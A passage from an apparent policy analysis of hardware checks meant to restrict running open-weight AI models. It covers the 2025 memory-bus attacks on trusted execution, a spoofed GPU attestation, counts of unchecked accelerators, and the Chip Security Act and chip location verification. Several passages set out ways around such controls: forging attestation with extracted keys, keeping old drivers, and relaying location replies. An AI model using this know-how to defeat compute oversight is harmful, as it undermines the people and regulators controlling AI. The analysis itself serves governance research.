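These ratings are one author's reading of published work, without an expert panel or laboratory tests. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view, and acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead in secret. The outdated remark about single-GPU protection suggests that at least commercial security features advance faster than the literature. A larger gap for open-weight models is that nearly all the taxonomy's controls target training, and Ansari found almost no published work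 on governing inference, the main use of a downloaded model.

### Attacks on server protections in 2025 and 2026

The three best-known attacks on trusted hardware in 2025 all targeted the main processors that confidential computing depends on. Each required physical access to the server and a home-made device attached to its memory modules, which sit outside the processor. All three broke SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single application. Battering RAM and TEE.fail also broke AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine, and TEE.fail broke Intel's equivalent, TDX.

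| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech and Purdue | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private researcher |
| Cost of equipment | Up to about $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used in current servers |
| What failed | Secrecy of SGX memory, including attestation keys | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory; AMD's SEV-SNP protections | Attestation for SGX and TDX; secrecy of keys under SEV-SNP |
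| GPU attestation | Not shown | Not shown | Bypassed |
| Vendors' response | Out of scope | Out of scope, though newer Intel chips offer partial protection | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. Before TEE.fail, the usual estimate for this kind of attack was about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* (2026) that hobbyists could carry out the attack with second-hand parts. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Money and equipment no longer exclude many people, so the main question is who can get to the machine.

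TEE.fail defeated Nvidia's attestation without breaking a GPU. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that let them sign false reports in the name of an Intel processor. They then took a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. A notebook program and the front end of a language model passed Nvidia's attestation while running without protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek, in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, that trust in the GPU depends on the protected virtual machine, so a false report from the processor undermines the GPU's report too. A customer who relied on such a report to confirm that a host was filtering an open-weight model would have had no sign of the deception.

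A stolen attestation key also does more damage than a single unlocked machine, because the researchers could use the key from one processor to sign false reports for any processor. A thief could do the same until the vendor discovered the theft and revoked the key. A lock that depends on a secret inside every device can therefore fail everywhere if one device is compromised, as Birkholz and colleagues warned about attestation in general.

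The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It has also told the researchers that it cannot update the memory encryption in processors already sold. For Battering RAM, Intel recommends a setting on newer processors that gives extra protection against the attack, and it does not plan to issue the standard public identifier for vulnerabilities.

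Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that used only software to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD's server processors. Earlier software faults have often had fixes. Intel and AMD issued fixes after BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used about $10 of equipment and came from the same group as Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek. But a fix protects only machines whose operators install it, and an operator who wants the protection to fail will not install it.

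### When the owner is the attacker

The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud customer, who distrusts the provider's software and some of its staff but expects the provider to lock the building. Intel advises anyone who relies on a report to find out how well the machine is guarded. But when an owner wants to run a forbidden model, nobody else guards the machine. According to Ansari, RAND's researchers concluded that the security features of existing chips do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

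Cryptocurrency projects have already tried to use this hardware to limit what its owners can do. Some let anyone join a network with a computer in any location, provided it presents a valid attestation report, so the hardware must restrain the operator of each computer. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator in one such network, BuilderNet, could steal confidential settings and profit from other people's trades without detection. Several projects responded by also checking that a machine was in a known cloud facility, and Chuang and colleagues suggest approving individual processors in secure locations. Both measures rely on knowing where the chip is and who guards it instead of trusting the chip.

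The attacks do not prove that a purpose-built lock would fail. All three exploited memory modules separate from the processor. An H100's memory sits in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues judge that probing it would be difficult and would probably destroy the card. Petrie's blocks hold only a public key, so an attacker could not extract a secret from one and use it to unlock the rest. The attacks show that a licence check would be much safer inside the GPU than in software that depends on the main processor. How much safer is unknown, because the off-switches have not been built and so cannot be tested as the existing machines were.

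Ansari argues that a lock need not be unbreakable. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware or licence logic, which existing techniques can address. A well-funded non-government group could tamper with a chip's voltage or read its secrets from its power use, so the aim against such a group is to make cheating cost more than compliance. A government could edit circuits under a microscope, but not on thousands of chips. Against governments, Ansari would settle for evidence of tampering, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material.

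Tamper evidence could work in a registered data centre. Inspectors could check seals, open a sample of chips and compare serial numbers with a register. An operator with thousands of accelerators would risk losing all of them by unlocking a few. But according to KU Leuven, someone with brief access to a server's motherboard can carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving any trace. Seals on the chip alone would not reveal such an attack, so inspectors would have to seal the whole server or keep cameras on it. These measures would not help in a house or small office that nobody inspects.

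Petrie set out to stop the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, with a secret billion-dollar project as the main adversary, because developing a leading model takes that many. Running one takes far fewer. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model of about a trillion parameters at 4 bits per weight. If an expert needed a week to defeat the lock on each chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take nearly 200 years of work, but unlocking eight would take two months.

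## How many unrestricted chips are already in use

A lock built into future AI chips would not affect the ones people already own. As far as the makers' documentation shows, no AI chip on sale today checks a model before running it, so all the chips already sold and still working are unrestricted. An expert who could buy eight old chips would not need to spend two months unlocking eight new ones. How much the old chips weaken a lock depends on how many exist, how long they keep working and how quickly new ones outnumber them.

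### Counting data-centre accelerators

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many accelerators the main makers have sold. Some chips are many times faster than others, so its *AI Chip Sales* converts them all into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number Nvidia's H100 can do. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and the Siyuan 590 from the Chinese company Cambricon as about 0.26. The unit measures rated speed but not memory, which often determines whether a large model fits on a chip.

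Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If buyers take three months to install a chip, about 16 million of these were running by then. If they take six months, about 12 million were running, which is the total sold by the middle of 2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 from the middle of 2025 to the middle of 2026, which implies that about 31 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of that period.

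Few companies publish sales by chip, so these figures are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the company's quarterly revenue from AI hardware among chip models, using remarks Nvidia makes to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. The results can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who said that through October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The agreement is close for a method based on estimated prices, although the Blackwell figure is about 15 per cent too low.

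The evidence for other makers is thinner. The table gives numbers of physical chips instead of H100-equivalents. The AMD figure is a rough estimate that divides Epoch's revenue figure by its price range for AMD's main accelerator in 2024.

| Chips | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, outside China | 4 million and 3 million, to October 2025 | Statement by Nvidia's chief executive |
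| Nvidia H20, made for China | About 1 million in 2024 | Analysts' estimates |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million in 2024 and 2025 | Amazon's own disclosure |
| Google TPU | About 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone | Sales by Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google |
| Huawei Ascend | About 450,000 in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025 | Analysts' estimates; the US Commerce Department put 2025 at 200,000 |
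| AMD Instinct | Perhaps 330,000 to 500,000 in 2024 | Revenue of over $5 billion, at $10,000 to $15,000 a chip |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | About 25,000 in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025 | Company's annual report |

These estimates can change substantially with new information. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. Two months earlier, Epoch had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 per cent, but of their number by only 5 per cent, because it concluded that Google had moved to faster versions sooner. Most of Epoch's ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it.

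Press reports can fail to distinguish physical chips from H100-equivalents. In August 2026 Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, put the world's data centres at about 20 million AI chips, citing Epoch, and expected about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million figure matches Epoch's figure for H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it may not be a count of physical chips.

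### Machines outside the count

Epoch leaves out gaming GPUs, although it notes that some people use them for AI. Its count covers dedicated accelerators, so it also omits Apple's computers, and Intel is not among the makers it tracks. Gaming cards and laptops are mass-market products, so the machines missing from the count probably outnumber the ones in it. Each of them is much weaker than a data-centre accelerator, but many can run an open-weight model. The llama.cpp project lists the following hardware:

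- Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the old T4 through the A100 and H100 to the B200
- Nvidia's gaming cards, including the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090
- Nvidia's Jetson boards, which go into robots and other devices, and its DGX Spark desktop computer
- Apple's own chips, including the Pro and Ultra versions
- AMD's MI300 accelerator and Radeon RX gaming cards
- Intel's Arc graphics cards
- ordinary processors (CPUs), with no graphics card

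The processor and graphics unit in Apple's chips share one pool of memory, so a Mac with a lot of memory can hold a model too large for most gaming cards.

Different models need very different hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes up 14 gigabytes in Ollama, according to Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*, so it just fits on a home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and would barely fit on a data-centre server with eight current GPUs. They would fill 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

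A check in new data-centre accelerators would therefore not restrict gpt-oss-20b, because people can run it on computers they already have. The check could help restrict a model the size of Kimi K3, because few people own hardware that can run it at a useful speed.

### How long accelerators last

Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator typically lasts three to six years. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, partly because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the stock.

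Epoch has also measured how long companies use a chip design to train the largest models. It recorded when each design was last used to train one of the ten largest models at the time, ranked by training computation. For the five designs it studied from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips can keep running smaller jobs for years after they stop being competitive for the most demanding work.

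AI chips often stay in use for more than five years. Goedecke, a software engineer arguing on his blog against a shorter estimate of chip lifespans, cites Google's claim that its eight-year-old TPUs are fully utilized. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020, so the oldest of these would have been more than five years old. Both companies benefit when investors believe their chips last a long time, but customers can still easily rent A100s.

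A company that retires a chip may also sell it. The chip then leaves a data centre that a regulator could find and may go to a buyer the regulator does not know about. Epoch's data cover sales of new chips and do not show how often this happens.

### When checked chips could arrive

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that securing on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years. Ansari gives the same range and adds a further four years for the controls to become widespread enough to be useful. Ansari takes these figures from Aarne and colleagues, who wrote the CNAS report, so the two estimates are not independent.

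The whole process would take five and a half to eight years. If it started at the beginning of 2027, the first chips would ship between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Open-weight models catch up with closed models much sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in October 2026 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

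CNAS also suggested that, as a quicker start, chip makers could send firmware updates containing an early form of operating licence to accelerators that they export, and improve the hardware in later generations. This could reach chips already in use, as long as their owners installed the update. Companies that depend on Nvidia for support would probably install it, but a determined weight holder could keep the old firmware. Under CNAS's stronger design, chips would not run out-of-date firmware, but that requires a security module that today's chips don't have.

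### How fast the old stock shrinks

A simple calculation shows what would happen to unchecked chips once checked ones went on sale. Suppose that the world's total computing capacity grows by a factor g each year, and that checked chips first ship T years from now. From then on every new chip has the check, and a fraction r of the old ones retires each year. After a further n years, the unchecked stock as a multiple of today's total stock is:

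U = gᵀ × (1 − r)ⁿ

Total computing has by then grown to g⁽ᵀ⁺ⁿ⁾ times today's, so the unchecked share is:

U / g⁽ᵀ⁺ⁿ⁾ = ((1 − r) / g)ⁿ

If capacity doubles every year, checked chips arrive in three years and 10 per cent of the old chips retire each year, the unchecked stock would be 2³ = 8 times today's when the first checked chips ship. Four years later it would have shrunk to 8 × 0.9⁴, or about 5.2 times today's. Total computing capacity would have grown to 2⁷ = 128 times today's, so unchecked chips would make up about 4 per cent of it. With about 31 million H100-equivalents sold by the middle of 2026, that would be roughly 160 million H100-equivalents.

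Li measured growth of 2.6 times a year, which is faster than doubling. At that rate, the unchecked stock reaches 17.6 times today's before the first checked chip ships. Four years later it is still 11.5 times today's, or about 360 million H100-equivalents. Its share of all computing has fallen to 1.4 per cent by then, because the total is about 800 times today's.

An 800-fold increase in seven years is hard to believe, since growth has already slowed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Spending on chips and data centres is also approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it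 will keep growing rapidly after 2026. The table therefore includes a slower case, along with variations in the other assumptions.

| Yearly growth | Years until checked chips ship | Old chips retiring yearly | Unchecked stock when they ship (today = 1) | Unchecked stock four years later | Share of all computing four years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 3 | 10% | 8.0 | 5.2 | 4.1% |
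| 2.6 times | 3 | 10% | 17.6 | 11.5 | 1.4% |
| 1.5 times | 3 | 10% | 3.4 | 2.2 | 13.0% |
| 2.0 times | 3 | 25% | 8.0 | 2.5 | 2.0% |
| 2.0 times | 1.5 | 10% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.1% |
| 2.0 times | 4 | 10% | 16.0 | 10.5 | 4.1% |

The 10 per cent rate implies an average chip life of about ten years, which is generous. A rate of 25 per cent implies about four years, which fits Epoch's range better, but the unchecked stock after seven years is still two and a half times what it is today.

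The unchecked share does not depend on the waiting time T. If the check starts four years from now instead of 18 months from now, the unchecked share four years after the start is the same, but there are more than five times as many unchecked chips. Faster growth makes the unchecked share smaller, because new chips outnumber old ones by more, but it makes the number of unchecked chips larger, because more of them ship before the check exists.

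### Why the share and the number matter to different people

The share matters for large-scale use because a company offering an unrestricted model to millions of people needs many chips and competes with companies that have newer ones. The chips already sold improve very unevenly from one generation to the next. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's work, Epoch's model gives Nvidia's GB300 eight times the capacity of an H200 for serving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). A test with Kimi K3 reached only about half the speed that Epoch's model predicted for the GB300, so the real advantage may be smaller. Still, a host restricted to old chips would need several times as many and would pay for the electricity to run them.

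Large operators are also easier to find. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's capacity. A government could bring most large-scale computing under a rule sooner by regulating these companies than by waiting for their chips to wear out. Hardware checks would then mainly help show that the companies were complying.

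A small group needs only enough chips to run one model, whatever fraction of the world's computing that is, so the absolute number of unchecked chips matters. The 29 per cent of capacity outside the five companies came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If those were all H100s, they would make about 320,000 clusters of 18, each large enough to hold Kimi K3's weights. In the first case in the table, about 160 million unchecked H100-equivalents remain after seven years. Even if the owners of 99 per cent of them would never rent or sell to such a group, the other 1 per cent would be enough for nearly 90,000 clusters of that size, although future models may need larger ones.

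A small group also has to get the chips, and rules on who may buy them do not always work. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips, though trade statistics alone can't prove it. At $35,000 for each GPU and its share of a server, that would be about 90,000 GPUs. Anyone able to divert a small fraction of that number could run the largest open models without a licence.

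### Chips from makers that don't take part

The calculation assumes that every maker adds the check on the same day. CNAS argues that this is feasible because the supply chain for the most advanced chips is in a few allied countries. But China is building its own accelerators and has little reason to install a US-designed check.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. The world's stock tripled to about 20 million that year, so Huawei made only about 4 per cent of the new capacity. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Huawei relied on silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on imported memory until the United States tightened its export controls. The US Commerce Department's much lower count of 200,000 Ascend chips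 may include only those that Huawei made entirely within China.

If Huawei kept even a 4 per cent share of new capacity and left out the check, about 8 per cent of the world's computing would be unchecked four years after the start, instead of 4 per cent. The contribution from old chips would keep shrinking, but Huawei's would not. Huawei's share could also grow, since Bloomberg reported plans to double production of its 910C chip in 2026. Cambricon also plans to expand, aiming for 500,000 accelerators, more than four times its 2025 sales.

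These chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, but a 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H100, so a group could run large models on a modest number of them. According to the GPU certificate proposal, China produces most of the strongest open-weight models. The developers of these models have good reason to make them run well on Chinese chips, especially while Nvidia's are hard to buy in China.

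AMD's accelerators would be easier to include, since AMD is subject to American law. Google's and Amazon's chips mostly stay in data centres that the two companies run or supply, so their owners could enforce a rule on their own machines without a lock.

### Would new CUDA versions force the check on new models?

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes putting the check into the next version of CUDA to get around the problem of old chips. Because newer GPUs tend to need recent versions of CUDA, the paper predicts that a future, very dangerous open-weight model would run efficiently only on GPUs whose software included the check.

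The argument is sound for new chips. Older versions of CUDA can't support a chip that Nvidia had not yet designed, so the buyer of a new GPU has to install a newer version, and Nvidia decides what is in it. But new models generally don't need new chips or new versions of CUDA. A new model may need new engine code, which mostly uses operations that older GPUs and CUDA versions already support. That is why llama.cpp can run the same models on an A100 from 2020 and on a current B200.

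The owner of an A100 could therefore keep today's CUDA version, install a new version of llama.cpp and run a model released years later. In 2021, early owners of an RTX 3060 could similarly avoid much of the mining limiter by keeping a driver that Nvidia had released by mistake. Nvidia could stop distributing old versions of CUDA, but it could not delete the copies people had saved.

Old software becomes less convenient with time. Engine developers eventually stop testing against old CUDA versions, and vLLM would probably drop them sooner than llama.cpp because it depends on more outside software. Some new models also use number formats that old chips handle slowly or not at all, so somebody has to convert the weights first. A company would find this expensive and might buy checked chips instead. An individual would have to find or compile a fork that still supported the old version.

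A check in CUDA would also miss every program that doesn't use CUDA. llama.cpp runs without it on other makers' hardware, and can use Nvidia's cards through Vulkan. Nvidia also writes the Vulkan driver for its cards, so it could add the check there, but weather models and games would then have to go through the same check. A check in the firmware would cover both CUDA and Vulkan on new Nvidia chips, but not other makers' chips.

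Running a large model on older GPUs is slower and costs more. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, will serve agents about 2.2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300, which would make it almost 18 times as fast as the H200. Using the older chips is a serious handicap for a business with many customers, but a group that wants answers for itself can wait longer or use more cards.

The penalty would also take effect slowly. If the world's computing capacity doubles every year, 10 per cent of old chips retire each year and every chipmaker takes part, 45 per cent of capacity would still be unchecked one year after the first checked chips shipped, and 20 per cent after two years. Many hosts could run a dangerous model released in the first year at nearly full speed on hardware they had bought the year before.

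## What lawmakers and Nvidia have required of chips

American lawmakers have come closest to requiring a lock on AI chips while trying to stop smuggling. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese buyers still get them. Smugglers usually import the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on, a researcher explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

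In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, said he wanted a law under which regulators would track chips after their sale and chips without a valid export licence would not start up (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). The tracking proposal became the Chip Security Act. Foster now plans to propose the startup restriction in 2027.

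### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, with Foster among the co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The chairman said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that their chips would not reach the Chinese military.

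Huizenga offered a newer text on 28 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that are already under American export controls and that the maker designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches. The duties apply when somebody exports a chip or moves it within or between foreign countries, but not to chips inside the United States.

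The act therefore does not cover most of the hardware on which people run open-weight models at home. An early draft already excluded consumer hardware, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If someone in Ohio bought eight data-centre GPUs, the act would not apply to those either.

Every covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether somebody has diverted it to a prohibited country. Commerce could accept any of these:

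- periodic inspections or stock counts at the site approved for the chips
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, as long as the company keeps continuous control of the chips
- a location signal, in which a chip answers a message from a trusted server
- another method that shows with significant confidence that the chip has not been diverted

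The Chip Security Act calls the company statements "attestations", but they are different from the signed reports that a chip produces about its own software. Neither inspections nor company statements require any change to the chip, so if Commerce accepted only those two, the act could take full effect without adding a security feature to any GPU.

Inspections also work badly if the operator knows when they will happen. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits. An operator could move smuggled chips out before the inspectors arrived. Nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits for this reason.

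The June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's work, and its examples are a kill switch and geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses limit how officials may read the act. They do not ban kill switches in general, because another clause preserves any enforcement powers Commerce has under other laws.

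If a check failed, the likely result would be a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Officials could then investigate and seek penalties, but the chip would keep working, in China or anywhere else.

Lawmakers have also given the government more time and discretion since 2025. The table draws on Rehman's comparison of the deadlines, the June text, and the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

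| | Bill of May 2025 | Text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years of the study |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Compulsory, within 180 days | Commerce may include them in a rule due within one year |
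| What counts as a mechanism | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism | The same, with inspections, company statements and location signals listed as examples |

If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, exported chips would need a first mechanism by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips without such mechanisms were on the market. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Huawei's growth could eventually justify a waiver.

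In early December 2026, whether any of this would become law depended on the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill in some form nearly every year. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate had not begun debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's summary of the House bill's technology provisions does not mention chip security, but it is not a complete list.

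The push to add the act to the defence bill grew stronger in November after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling, and the company says it follows export law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated revised language for the bill, and that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

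On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 per cent. So the Chip Security Act was not yet part of an agreed final defence bill, and its wording could still change.

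### Whether a location signal would work

The location signal is the one listed method that involves the chip itself. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

d ≤ (c × t) / 2

The distance between server and chip is at most ct/2, where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is farther than that, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip might be in China or just have a slow connection.

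Critics cited by CSIS say an operator could fool such checks with proxies or artificial delays. In this test, an added delay only makes a chip look farther away, and a proxy near the server does not help if it has to forward the message to a chip in China and wait for the signature. A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's signing key and leave a small device in Malaysia to answer with it. The TEE.fail researchers extracted such a key from an Intel processor, but not from a GPU.

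Chips may also fail to reply for ordinary reasons. Some data centres are kept offline for security, and CSIS notes that large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but it would still help officials choose where to look. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the bureau had no idea which exported chips to investigate first.

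The scheme would cost little. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the firmware update might cost under $1 million, according to Transformer. The scheme would also need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using Google's cloud servers.

Nvidia and its industry association have given different impressions of whether the act is practical. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could comply, but never put this in writing. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site that reported on his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, says Nvidia neither confirmed his account nor answered requests for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called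 its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible.

Foster co-sponsors the act, so he has an interest in making it look easy to carry out, and the association represents companies that would benefit if it looked hard. Both could be partly right. Nvidia may be able to locate its own GPUs in the data centres of customers who cooperate, while other chipmakers lack the tools or fear having to guarantee results against smugglers. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the AI chips in its data centres, which supports Foster on the easier task of locating chips whose owners cooperate.

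### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has since started to require some of this itself. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

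On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due at a Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says these providers specialise in AI computing. The tool will verify which chips they have and where those chips are, so that Commerce can audit them. Nvidia will also send people to check that delivered chips have stayed at the authorised sites.

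Fleet Intelligence so far covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, or about 1.4 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. The share is lower if later sales are included. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

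The announcement was a change of position. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. At the hearing on 3 December he conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed the supply chain, where the culprit might be a customer of a customer of a customer, and insisted that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

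Fleet Intelligence monitors performance, so Nvidia could conceivably use it to distinguish training from other work, as Rahman and Tajdari did with similar readings. But Nvidia has announced the tool only as a check on identity and location.

### Foster's plan for licences

Under the Chip Security Act, officials could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but could not switch it off. According to Infobae, Foster will propose a stronger law in 2027 that would require anyone running advanced processors to hold a licence, and each processor to verify its licence before it connects. This resembles his second aim of 2025, to stop unlicensed chips from starting, which he said would be technically harder than locating them.

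Foster has not published a text, so it is not yet known how often a licence would expire, who would issue it, or whether it would cover chips already sold. Most of the proposal's value depends on these details. A chip that checks its licence only at installation would keep working if it were smuggled afterwards, whereas one whose licence expires every month would eventually stop. Chips that can enforce an expiring licence against a hostile owner, such as those with the off-switches Petrie designed, do not yet exist.

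Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January, which may help him. But Republicans co-wrote the Chip Security Act and supported it partly because it is mild, and President Trump could veto a stricter bill.

A company with a valid licence like Foster's could still run any open-weight model. The government could add conditions, for example by renewing a hosting company's licence only if the company passed an audit of its safety filters. That would restrict large hosts, but the chip would not detect violations. Enforcement would depend on auditors, and a licensed owner who ignored the conditions could run an unfiltered model until the licence ran out.

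### Would buyers accept such chips?

Nvidia made the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the chip. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track their users' locations or be disabled remotely.

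Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors and argued that building either into a GPU was a bad idea, according to Transformer. Transformer also notes that the Chip Security Act requires neither, and that timing a signal reveals only a chip's rough location and none of its data. That distinction hardly mattered to Nvidia, because it could lose foreign customers over suspected location tracking as well as suspected kill switches or backdoors.

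The dispute shows how a rival government reacts to the suspicion that a chip contains a lock. It is weaker evidence about buyers, because China wants its companies to use domestic chips and so has reason to cast doubt on American ones. China also objected when Congress moved to put three chip measures into the defence bill. That complaint, which Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, concerned several kinds of export restrictions.

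Chinese companies' behaviour suggests the opposite, at least for chips without locks. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. These buyers clearly wanted the hardware, but they might have paid much less for a GPU that needed a monthly signature from Washington.

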